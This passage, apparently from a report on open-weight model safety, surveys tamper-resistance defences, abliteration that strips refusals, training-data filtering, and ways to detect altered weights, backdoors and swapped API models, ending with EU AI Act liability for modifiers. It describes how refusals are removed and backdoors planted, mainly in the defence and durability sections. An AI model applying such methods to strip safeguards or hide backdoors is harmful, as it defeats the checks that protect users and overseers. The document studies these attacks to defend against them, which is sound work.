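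A newer self-destructing method, SEAM, which Yuhui Wang, Rongyi Zhu and Ting Wang published in 2025, tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Write g_h for the gradient of the loss on harmful text and g_b for the gradient on harmless text. A small fine-tuning step of size η on harmful text changes the harmless loss by about

−η g_b·g_h = −η ‖g_b‖ ‖g_h‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. SEAM trains the model to make cos φ as negative as possible. If both gradients have length 2, cos φ is −0.5 and η is 0.1, the step lowers the harmful loss by 0.4 but raises the harmless loss by 0.2. Someone who continues in this way should end up with a model that is willing to help and bad at everything. The formula holds only for small steps, and only for people who follow the gradient.

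### The dispute over durability

Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps or examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences withstand several hundred steps when other researchers run the attacks. Defences that last longer tend to greatly reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites two outside evaluations which found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model's writing noticeably worse.

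Hossain and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. They attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. Under its worst attack, every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 while keeping most of its abilities. Five of the 21 were versions of Llama 3 8B with a published defence. Of these defences, TAR did best, lowering the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the TAR model answered only about 18% of general questions correctly before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Answers in the wrong format accounted for eight points of that gap. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none of the defences both resisted all the attacks and kept the model useful.

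Tamirisa and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They acknowledged that TAR's robustness varied against fine-tuning methods that need less compute, such as LoRA, and against learning rates unlike those in its training. They replied that developers can fix such weaknesses by adding the relevant attack to the simulations, and demonstrated one such fix. Some evidence also supports tuning defences more carefully. Against an attack of at most 64 steps with 2% harmful data, a tuned version of a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but no tuned defence got the score below 0.82 against the full attack.

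The two sides mostly measured different things, which explains some of the disagreement. TAR's best results are for dangerous knowledge, while Hossain and colleagues tested refusals, for which Tamirisa and colleagues had reported only a small gain. But the critics are right about what matters to a developer, because a patch helps only if the developer knows about the attack before release. Nobody can patch copies people have already downloaded. For now, I would be wary of any durability figure that comes only from the people who built the defence.

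### Direct edits

TAR and SEAM both prepare a model for fine-tuning, but people can also edit weights directly, without any training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested whether the protection carries over. They applied abliteration, the direct edit that removes refusals, to protected and unprotected versions of Llama 3.1 8B:

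| | Harmful requests answered, before the edit | Harmful requests answered, after the edit | General knowledge, before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 13% | 85% | 68.0% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 63.0% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 47.4% |

SEAM gave almost no protection against this edit, as expected from its formula. It penalises steps along the harmful gradient, and the edit involves no such steps.

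TAR did better here, but its result is less reliable than it appears in the table. In a second experiment by Kuo and colleagues, on the same model and benchmark, the edit succeeded against TAR 83% of the time. On another benchmark, the paper gives TAR's figure as 33% in one place and 77% in another. The scoring also favours the edit, because a request counted as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit worked. With a single version chosen in advance, the edited SEAM model still answered 58% of requests, while the TAR model answered 6%.

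Kuo and colleagues propose simulating the edit during training as a partial remedy, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. In the second experiment, this cut the edit's success rate from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning succeeded about 77% of the time with or without it. When the remedy was combined with TAR, the edit succeeded 67% of the time and fine-tuning 43%. Training against one kind of change evidently gives little protection against another. These tests used a fixed, well-known edit, and an AI editor that can spend hours trying different versions, as Astra did with Qwen, might do better.

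### Leaving dangerous material out of training

O'Brien and colleagues took the other approach and trained models that had never seen much of the dangerous material. They focused on biology that could be relevant to weapons, and filtered the training text in up to two stages. First, a program searched each document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, which made up more than 90% of the text, were kept without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it judged to be about the dangerous topics. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

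The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list had flagged, about 8% of the original text. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of biology, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal signals on dangerous subjects.

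Direct edits will probably work poorly on these models too, since editing seems much better at removing an obstacle than at supplying knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues altered the models' internal signals during a run, but didn't test weight edits. The alterations raised scores on multiple-choice questions but not when the model had to judge each answer separately, so they suspect the method mainly helped the models guess.

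However carefully its training data was filtered, a model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt, for example from a web search. Circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with documents supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could also read it without the model. That is fair for a single fact, but less so for a task that requires combining many documents.

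The attack's 10,000 steps also took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours. That would cost about $70 at the $2 per GPU-hour implied by Anthropic's estimate for GLM-5.3. Attacking a larger model would cost more, but the main obstacle is finding hundreds of millions of tokens of suitable text, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is. Still, filtering is unusual because it makes a modifier need a lot of data, where otherwise they would need little or none.

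Filtering succeeds for some harms and fails for others, and explaining why is the first of 16 open technical problems that Casper and colleagues list. It seems to work for whole fields of science, but much less well for general tendencies such as toxicity or for very narrow topics. Filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Hacking is an especially awkward case because attackers need much of the same knowledge as programmers and defenders.

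### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). The model is in the 3-trillion-weight class (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without these cuts.

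This reduction is modest. The model failed twice as many tasks but still solved four in five, which an attacker will care about more. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, so K3.1 Pro still improved by 47.7 percentage points, instead of the 57.2 that it would otherwise have gained. K3 was already fairly capable, as NIST, the US standards agency, had found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model for hacking in June.

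One likely reason is that hacking overlaps with programming, and K3.1 Pro is nearly as good at programming as Claude Opus 5.5 on one test. Another is that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so if it filtered only the new material, everything K3 had already learned about hacking stayed in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered from the start of training. Moonshot's figures are for the model as released, and someone might recover some of the lost 9.5 points by fine-tuning it.

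K3 itself may have had an unplanned gap in its training. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an American accusation that Moonshot trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced questions about hacking, so those answers would contain little about it, which could explain why K3 was so much better at other things than at hacking. If that is right, the missing data held K3 back for only a few months, until Moonshot trained it further.

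### Testing for misuse before release

Whatever defence a model has, its developer can fine-tune it towards misuse as skilfully as possible before publication and measure the result. This shows what a determined modifier would get. Testing the model only with its refusals intact would miss this, because a modifier removes those first.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss for tampering before publishing its weights in 2025, and described the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released by October 2025, and only gpt-oss's reported a tampering test. The documentation for six families mentioned selecting training data with safety in mind, but none mentioned training for tamper resistance or releasing the model in stages. Developers may have done more than they documented, but *The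 Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) also found no public evidence that leading developers thoroughly test what their models can do without safeguards.

Thinking Machines Lab ran such a test on Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open-weight models it released in 2026. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' worst capabilities, internal tests, and early access for four outside organisations. This work covered general misuse, vulnerable users, weapons and hacking, and loss of control. The company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

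That standard is reasonable for a single release, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available. But if every developer is allowed to match the most dangerous open model and slightly exceed it, the risk from the whole industry can rise a lot without any one release adding much. As an example of the standard in practice, Moonshot reports that its filter lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above that of DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which was 85.7%, to below it. Thinking Machines Lab does say that staying behind the most dangerous models is not enough, and that it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

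The result of a misuse test also depends on the skill and effort of the people who run it. The test gives a lower limit on what a modifier could achieve, and that limit becomes outdated as methods improve. A developer that wants to publish its model has some reason not to try too hard to misuse it, which is a good argument for letting outsiders do the fine-tuning as well.

### Whether delay and cost are worth having

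There is a strong argument that no safeguard in published weights can last. The modifier can change every weight, try as often as they like and hide their failures. Attack methods improve while the published file stays the same. Even a model that lacks some knowledge can learn it from new data, as it would have in its original training. Only one person has to succeed, because everyone else can download the result.

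Resistance still has value despite these problems. Many people who would misuse a model if it took one prompt will not assemble a large dataset or spend weeks on failed attempts. Some who succeed will keep the result to themselves, and sharing sites can remove some of the copies others upload. Delay also gives defenders time, which helps most in computer security, where they can use the months gained to find and repair the flaws a model would exploit. It probably helps less against weapons, where better defences can take years to build.

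A safeguard that a skilled person can remove in an afternoon mostly deters people who would have downloaded someone else's modified copy anyway. Current evidence suggests that hardened refusals fit this description better than filtered training data does, at least for subjects that a developer can separate from the rest of science. Casper and colleagues consider all these methods imperfect and argue for using several together.

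### Releasing weights in stages

A developer can also gain time by delaying full publication. A model that is too risky to publish today might be acceptable once defenders have caught up. In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through its own servers or to selected partners, watches how they use it, and widens access if nothing alarming happens. Zhipu's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 was a short version of this. Thinking Machines Lab suggests monitored access, hosted fine-tuning and early access for vetted defenders as possible stages, and would choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each point.

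Casper and colleagues note that a developer planning to publish a model's weights would typically allow harmful training data in hosted fine-tuning before release, because the purpose is to see what people will do once they have the weights. A provider of a closed model, by contrast, wants to block such data. Misusers have little reason to disguise their data if nobody blocks it, although some may prefer to wait until the weights are released and nobody is monitoring their use.

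More technical kinds of partial release are further from use. A developer could publish most of a model's layers and keep the rest on its own servers, so that nobody can run the model without the developer's servers. But outsiders can often reconstruct a small missing part, and the two parts have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down. A developer could also publish encrypted weights, with a method that lets people run the model without decrypting them. Existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, which is about 0.01% or less of the size of a model like GLM-5.3.

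Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that every stage involves a compromise. Wider access lets more defenders learn by working with capable models, but it also lets in more people who might misuse them. If the stages take too long, the lessons will be about a model that others have already overtaken. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so if a developer delays, a competitor may publish an equally capable model first.

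## Finding out whether a model has been changed

No known safeguard in published weights is permanent, so people who rely on a model need ways to find out whether somebody has changed it. A company that downloads a model may want to know whether its file matches the one the developer published and, if not, what differs and whether the difference makes the model behave badly. A customer who uses a model over the internet has no file to inspect and can only ask whether the service runs the model it advertises. These questions need separate checks, and a model can pass one and fail another.

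### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short number that software computes from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common type, produces a 256-bit number, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash. Anyone who knows the hash of the published file can compare it with the hash of their own copy, and if the two match, the files are identical. This takes no knowledge of AI and doesn't require running the model.

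An attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash printed next to it, so the user needs a way to confirm that the hash is right. A digital signature solves this. The publisher uses a secret key to compute a signature from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that hash. An attacker without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for an altered file.

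Models usually come as many files, including weights, settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends signing a manifest, a single list of every file's hash. The Open Source Security Foundation's signing format works this way (OpenSSF, 2025). A manifest also makes it easier to notice a separate LoRA add-on that isn't on the list.

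A signature shows who vouches for a file, but not whether the file is safe. CoSAI distinguishes claims that a file is unaltered, claims about how somebody made it, and claims about its properties, such as a test score. Each claim is only as reliable as the person who signs it. The start-up that sells GLM-5.3 without refusals could put a valid signature on its version. But anyone who checked for a signature would have spotted the fake company accounts on Hugging Face, because a stranger can't sign as Visa.

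The timing of the signature also matters. If a malicious employee alters the weights after training and the company signs them just before publication, the signature covers the altered weights. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. These signatures form a provenance record, to which each person who fine-tunes or converts the model can add a signed entry.

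Some publishers now routinely sign their models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. A signature protects users only if someone checks it, and checking is less common. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that checking signatures is still a manual step in the systems that download models onto servers.

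### Rounded copies

Many people download a quantized copy of a model, instead of the file the developer signed, so that it fits on a home computer. In a quantized copy, somebody has rounded the weights to about four bits each. Rounding changes nearly every byte, so the copy's hash can't match the original's. Whoever did the rounding could also have changed something else, and the developer's signature would not reveal it.

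One remedy is to repeat the rounding and compare the results. Software developers already check ordinary programs in a similar way. Independent testers can rebuild more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, and get identical files. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, the usual format for quantized models. None of the 198 they could assess recorded everything needed to repeat the rounding exactly.

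The missing information is often minor. For 148 of the 198, the source weights and any calibration data were available. Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four repositories. Using only the published description, they failed every time. Once they added how the software rounded intermediate results and, for some models, how many bits each matrix got, they recreated seven of the eight files exactly on a standard PC processor. One compiler setting made the output identical on all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Publishers could therefore make most of these copies checkable by recording a few more settings, though a match would show only that the weights were rounded as described and would not rule out earlier changes to the source weights.

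### Comparison with a trusted original

If a model file differs from a trusted original, subtracting the original weights from the file's weights shows which layers changed and by how much. If the change was a ROME edit, the difference can also reveal which subject the edit was about.

Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, show why. ROME's change to a matrix is

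Δ = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where k is the key that stands for the subject, v is the new value, and C summarises the keys of ordinary text. Multiplying by C cancels the C⁻¹:

ΔC = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Every row of ΔC is now a multiple of k. In the earlier two-by-two example, subtracting the old weights from the new gives Δ = [[1.6, 0.4], [0, 0]]. Multiplying by C = [[1, 0], [0, 4]] gives

ΔC = [[1.6, 1.6], [0, 0]]

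The first row is proportional to the edit's key, (1, 1), so an auditor who knew nothing about the edit has recovered the key's direction from the weights.

A key is a list of numbers, so the auditor still has to find out whose name it belongs to. They run the original model on a list of candidate names and see whose key points the same way. If an edit covers N facts, the rank of Δ (the number of independent directions in it) is normally N, and the rows of ΔC are mixtures of N keys. Sun and colleagues then score each candidate by how much of its key lies in the space that those rows span:

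ρ = ‖Vᵀk‖ / ‖k‖

The columns of V are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span this space. A candidate whose key lies in the space scores 1. In the small example, the key (1, 1) scores 1 and the key (1, 0) scores 0.71. Real keys have thousands of entries, so unrelated names are much easier to separate than in this example.

For batches of 10 to 100 edits with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, Sun and colleagues identified between 93% and 100% of the edited subjects in three models with 6 to 8 billion weights. When they compared only the models' outputs, they identified between 43% and 96% of the subjects for batches of 100 edits. They also looked for the question behind each edit by checking where the edited model had become much more certain of its answer. On CounterFact, the right question was among their top 20 guesses at least 94% of the time, but was the top guess only about half the time.

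These results assume that the auditor has both sets of weights and a list of candidates that includes the right one. This is realistic for an update to an open-weight model that supposedly corrects a few facts about named people, but less realistic if the auditor has no idea what the edit might concern. Sun and colleagues mainly present the method as a threat to privacy, because an edit meant to delete somebody's phone number can reveal whose number it was. They also suggest that regulators and other outsiders could use it to check that an update does only what its publisher claims.

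Other changes are easier to locate than to interpret. Subtracting the original weights from the current ones would show exactly where a merged LoRA add-on or Astra's repair of Qwen had altered them. But the rows of the difference may not correspond to anything with a name, so the auditor would have to run the model to find out what the change does.

### Finding and reversing edits without the original

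Sometimes no trusted original is available. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* describes a way to recover the new answer, such as "Paris", from an edited matrix alone. The researchers trained part of the model on 600 edited matrices to name the answer each edit had inserted. On new edits, it was right between 88% and nearly 100% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 85% of the time for kinds of facts it had not seen in training. However, the training edits were made to the same base model. An auditor who can make such edits usually has the original too, and could subtract its weights from the edited ones instead.

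The same researchers can often undo an edit without knowing what it was. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, which standard software can list in order of strength:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

ROME has to make the new fact unusually strong, so most of the edit ends up in the first few pieces. Deleting up to 15 of them restored the original next word for 94% of edited facts in GPT-2 XL, 80% in Llama 3 8B and 63% in Qwen2.5 7B, where about a quarter of the edits remained. The repaired Llama 3 did as well as the edited one on six general tests.

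Deleting pieces can also help detect an edit. The researchers gave models random passages from Wikipedia and counted how many different continuations appeared as they deleted more pieces. GPT-J produced an average of 2.46 different continuations with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited weights. In Llama 3, the averages were closer, at 1.84 and 1.36, so the method would probably misjudge more individual models. Another approach is to test facts one at a time. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that a small classifier, using a model's outputs and internal signals, can detect facts edited with ROME or MEMIT. This approach requires a list of facts to test.

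Removing every edit is a blunt remedy, because a company may have made useful corrections to the same model. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, try to remove only the edits that somebody has identified as harmful. They shrink individual entries within the strongest pieces instead of deleting whole pieces. In their main test, they made 100 edits and then reversed 50. These are two of the better and worse results, measured by how often the model's next word was the desired one:

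| Model and editing method | Reversed facts match the original model | Other edits still work |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ROME | 95% | 93% |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 41% | 49% |

With AlphaEdit on Llama 3, the repair failed to restore most of the targeted facts and lost half of the edits it was meant to keep. A company with the original weights would do better to start again from them and redo the corrections it wants.

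### Testing for harmful behaviour

Most fine-tuning is benign, so detecting a change to a model doesn't show that the change is harmful. The most direct test is to run the model, which easily reveals missing refusals. False facts are harder to find unless the tester asks about the right subject. In the study that tested the small classifier, inserting misinformation into Llama 3 8B with ROME changed its scores on four general tests by at most 1.3 percentage points.

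Backdoors are harder still. Suppose that a trigger would appear by chance in one prompt in a million, and that a tester tries 10,000 prompts. The chance of hitting the trigger at least once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

This is why researchers want to find backdoors by inspecting the weights. Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether AI models can do this just by reading them. They gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two language models as plain text, told it that one was poisoned, and asked which. Astra could read and write files but could not run code. The models had 190 million weights, and a poisoned model produced gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared.

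| What Astra had to pick out | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
| model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 |
| add-on with a malicious persona | 23 of 32 |
| add-on with a backdoor, high reasoning effort | 13 of 32 |
| add-on with a backdoor, extra-high effort | 17 of 32 |

Somebody guessing between two options would get 7 or more out of 10 right about 17% of the time, so the second result is weak evidence, as Goworek and colleagues acknowledge. The third result is stronger, because a guesser would get 23 or more out of 32 right only 1% of the time. But that calculation assumes the 32 cases are independent, and they all came from four add-ons, two harmless and two malicious. On add-ons with backdoors, Astra did no better than chance.

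Astra never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour in any of these tests. It succeeded with the first model because the gibberish contained tokens that ordinary text almost never includes, so the weights for those tokens looked trained in one model and untouched in the other. Astra mistook these tokens for the trigger. In the model poisoned afterwards, it usually pointed to the weights for the end of a text and wrongly concluded that the model would stop early.

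The comparison was also easier than most real audits. Astra always had a clean model to compare with the poisoned one and was told that exactly one was poisoned. A company that downloads a single model has neither advantage. Because every pair included a poisoned model, the test also couldn't measure how often Astra would raise a false alarm. Letting Astra run code or the models themselves would probably help, as it did in the sycophancy test by Takehi and colleagues. For now, an AI auditor that reads weights might help decide which models to examine more closely, but it can't establish that a model is clean.

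### Why most alarms may be false

Scanning many models can also produce more false alarms than correct detections when few of the models have been altered. Suppose a platform scans 10,000 models, of which 1% have a hidden harmful alteration, and its scanner detects 70% of the altered models and wrongly flags 5% of the others. With these invented figures, the scanner would correctly flag 70 models and wrongly flag 495.

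| | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Altered | 100 | 70 |
| Not altered | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 565 |

Only 70 of the 565 flagged models, or about 12%, are altered. If the platform deleted every flagged model, it would remove seven unaltered models for each altered one, and 30 altered models would stay online. The scanner is still useful because a flagged model is 12 times as likely to be altered as one picked at random, but somebody has to examine the flagged models.

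Lowering the false-alarm rate raises the share of flagged models that are actually altered much more than improving detection does. If the scanner caught all 100 altered models but still had a 5% false-alarm rate, 17% of the flagged models would be altered. With 70% detection and 0.1% false alarms, the share would be 88%. With 70% detection and 5% false alarms, running a second, independent check with the same error rates on the flagged models would raise the share from 12% to 66%, but the two checks together would miss 51 of the 100 altered models. A published detection rate is therefore of little use in judging how well a scanner would work on a large platform unless the false-alarm rate is also published.

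### Testing a remote service

A customer of a remote service sends prompts and gets text back. The provider may have a reason to use a cheaper model than the one advertised, such as an older release or a copy with heavily rounded weights. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an earlier audit in which 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with Meta's published weights. That doesn't prove that 11 providers were dishonest, because honest providers also change settings that affect the text.

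If the advertised model is open-weight, the auditor can run a trusted copy and measure how surprising that copy finds the service's answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, does this word by word. Let sₜ be the surprise at token t, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the trusted copy gives it. Let Hₜ be the surprise the copy would expect on average at that point, and σₜ² its variance. The score for a whole answer is

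z = [(s₁ − H₁) + (s₂ − H₂) + …] / √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

If the answers came from the advertised model, z should usually be near zero, and by the normal approximation it exceeds 3 for about 1 in 740 answers. It exceeds 3 more often for answers from a different model. Before counting the answers with z above 3, the software adjusts for temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, because an honest provider's setting shifts z for all the answers together. The software raises an alarm if the count is still higher than the advertised model would produce under a range of normal settings.

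In tests on 26 services that the researchers classed as honest, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. An audit used 200 requests and cost less than 16 cents. The researchers also simulated providers that answered 10% of requests with another model. In 13 of 16 settings, an audit caught the substitution at least 69% of the time. In the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model at the same size, and audits caught it 42%, 33% and 0% of the time.

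Older tests did worse under these conditions. One, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), ranks the service's answer among answers from a trusted copy. If both come from the same model, every rank should be equally likely. *API-TAIL* reports that this test, when adjusted to tolerate the same range of honest settings, caught none of the 10% substitutions in the main comparisons on short answers. *API-TAIL* was comparing a competing method with its own, but any test will miss more cheating if it accepts more variation as honest.

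Auditors of closed models have no trusted copy to run, but they can compare a reseller with the developer's own service. Bruckner asks each model for a random single word, such as a number between 1 and 100, a colour or a city. The answers aren't very random, and the most common ones differ between models. Bruckner put ten such questions in four languages to 165 models, at a total cost of about $34. At the threshold where the false alarm and miss rates are equal, both were 7.3%. They rose to 10.6% with about 120 short requests instead of the full set.

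The false-alarm figure comes from comparing two halves of the answers from the same model, which is easier than comparing two companies' servers. When Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that offered the same model, 10 pairs differed by more than the study's range for different models. Some of those providers may have been serving something other than the advertised model, but honest differences in settings could also explain the results. *KBF* (2026) makes a similar comparison but uses questions at the edge of what the advertised model knows.

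All these tests are meant to detect a different model, not a small change to the right one. Editing one fact or adding a backdoor would hardly affect which colour a model names as its favourite, so a service could pass every test while running a model with altered weights.

### Attestation by secure hardware

The secure processors used for confidential computing can in principle let customers of a remote service use a hash to detect any change to a model's weights. Liu and Tsai describe this kind of hardware, called a trusted execution environment, as signing a statement of which program ran on which inputs. The processor signs with a key that the chip's maker has certified. If the statement includes a hash of the weights, the customer can compare it with the hash the developer published.

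This would also work for closed models, because a hash doesn't reveal the weights. A customer such as the Pentagon could test one version of a model and then confirm that a cloud provider still runs exactly that version. But as with any hash, a harmful model that its developer approved would pass. The customer also has to trust the chip's maker, and the provider has to offer attestation. If it doesn't, the customer's only option is a statistical test, which doesn't need the provider's cooperation.

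### Who can check what

| Question | User | Hosting platform | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are these the published weights? | yes, with a published hash or signature | yes, at upload | yes, for any copy it can get |
| What differs from the original? | yes, if the original is open-weight | yes, if it hosts both files | yes, also for closed models |
| Does the model behave badly? | on the user's own tasks | with standard tests on many models | most thoroughly, mainly for its own models |
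| Does a service run the model it names? | statistical tests, or attestation where offered | with certainty only on its own servers | can provide reference answers and hashes |

Platforms currently do much less than this table would allow. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site scans every file for malicious code each time somebody uploads a change. Outside companies' scanners also look for such code, according to the site's *Third-party scanner*. None of these scans examines what the weights do.

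Hugging Face also marks changes that their author has signed. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. NVIDIA's catalogue marks signed models with a badge. Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has worked with OpenSSF on building signing into uploads.

Youssef and colleagues point out that sharing platforms don't check whether an uploaded model matches its description, for example as a known model improved for medical questions. A platform could check part of this, because it often hosts both the upload and the original model named in the description. It could subtract one model's weights from the other's and publish which layers changed and by how much. This wouldn't show whether the change was harmful, but users would learn if a supposed medical fine-tune had altered only one matrix, or if a supposedly identical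 copy differed from the original. Unlike a backdoor scanner, this comparison would produce almost no false alarms for files in the same format, because any difference it reported would be real.

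## Who answers for a modified model in law

If someone alters a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests and uploads it, criminal law applies to anyone who uses it to break into computers, as it would if they had used any other software. The law is less clear about who should have tested the model, documented the change or kept the file off the internet before anyone did harm. The candidates are the developer, the modifier, the site that hosts the file, and the deployer (the business that puts the model to use).

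### The European Union's one-third rule

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts the duties for a general-purpose model on its provider. A provider develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The Act mentions that people may fine-tune existing models into new ones, but it doesn't say when this makes them providers. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

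Systemic risk is the large-scale danger that the most capable models may pose, for example to public health or safety. The Act presumes a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's (2025) indicative criterion for a significant change is that modifying the model took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

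A modifier who doesn't know how much compute it took to train the original model, and can't estimate it, uses a third of a fixed number instead. The fixed number is 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk and 10²³ if it doesn't, so the thresholds are about 3.3 × 10²⁴ and 3.3 × 10²² operations.

A customer of a fine-tuning service may not count as the modifier. The Commission decides case by case whether the customer or the original provider made the change, and says control over the weights may be an important factor.

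### How far most changes fall below the threshold

A standard estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. For a model with 70 billion weights, fine-tuning once on a million tokens takes

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁶ ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations

If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about a third of that, 3.3 × 10²⁴. The modifier would have to train on roughly 8 trillion tokens to reach it.

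The model's size cancels out of the comparison. If the original training used D tokens and the modifier trains all the weights on D′ tokens, then

6ND′ > (1/3) · 6ND is the same as D′ > D/3

The Commission chose a relative threshold partly to treat people who modify large and small models equally. But with this threshold, the rule in effect measures how much data the modifier used for ordinary fine-tuning, and many of the most consequential changes need very little data.

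| Change | Compute used | Threshold | Threshold ÷ compute used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model on a million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 8 million |
| Teaching the *Deep Ignorance* models the biology left out of their training | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 7.6 × 10²¹ | 600 |
| Removing GLM-5.3's refusals in 2,200 GPU-hours | about 8 × 10²¹ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 400 |
| Editing one fact with ROME | no training run | any | – |

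The GLM-5.3 row assumes that each GPU performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, close to the top speed of a common data-centre GPU, and uses the fallback threshold for systemic risk. The work would still have used only a quarter of the compute needed to reach the lower fallback threshold. The *Deep Ignorance* attack used 300 million tokens, far more data than the other changes in the table, but it also falls well short. The *Deep Ignorance* models are also so small that they fall below the 10²³ operations that the Commission uses as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose.

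### Whether a small change can still be significant

Compute is only an indicator, so a modification that uses little compute could in principle make someone a provider. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, interprets the guidelines this way. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) also says that significance depends on the individual case and is generally presumed above the one-third compute threshold.

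The European Commission summarizes this more narrowly in its answers to common questions, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. It also says that the guidelines aren't binding, that each case needs its own assessment, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

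Under the broader reading, teaching a model a dangerous subject is the easiest case to classify, because it changes what the model can do. Correcting one fact would almost never be significant. Removing refusals is harder to classify because it adds little capability but leads the model to answer far more harmful requests, and a significant change in systemic risk is enough by itself.

There are two good replies to this argument. First, the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to classify a model as free of systemic risk, so in its view a model that refuses dangerous requests may already carry the risk that removing the refusals exposes. Second, one reason the guidelines give for moving duties to a modifier is that the original provider couldn't reasonably foresee the change in risk, but any developer that publishes weights today can foresee that somebody will remove the refusals.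 These points suggest that the developer of a systemic-risk model should plan for that removal, but they give little reason to excuse the person who does it.

The test is least suited to backdoors. A backdoor may barely change a model's generality or capabilities, and its effect on systemic risk depends on what the trigger does and who runs the model.

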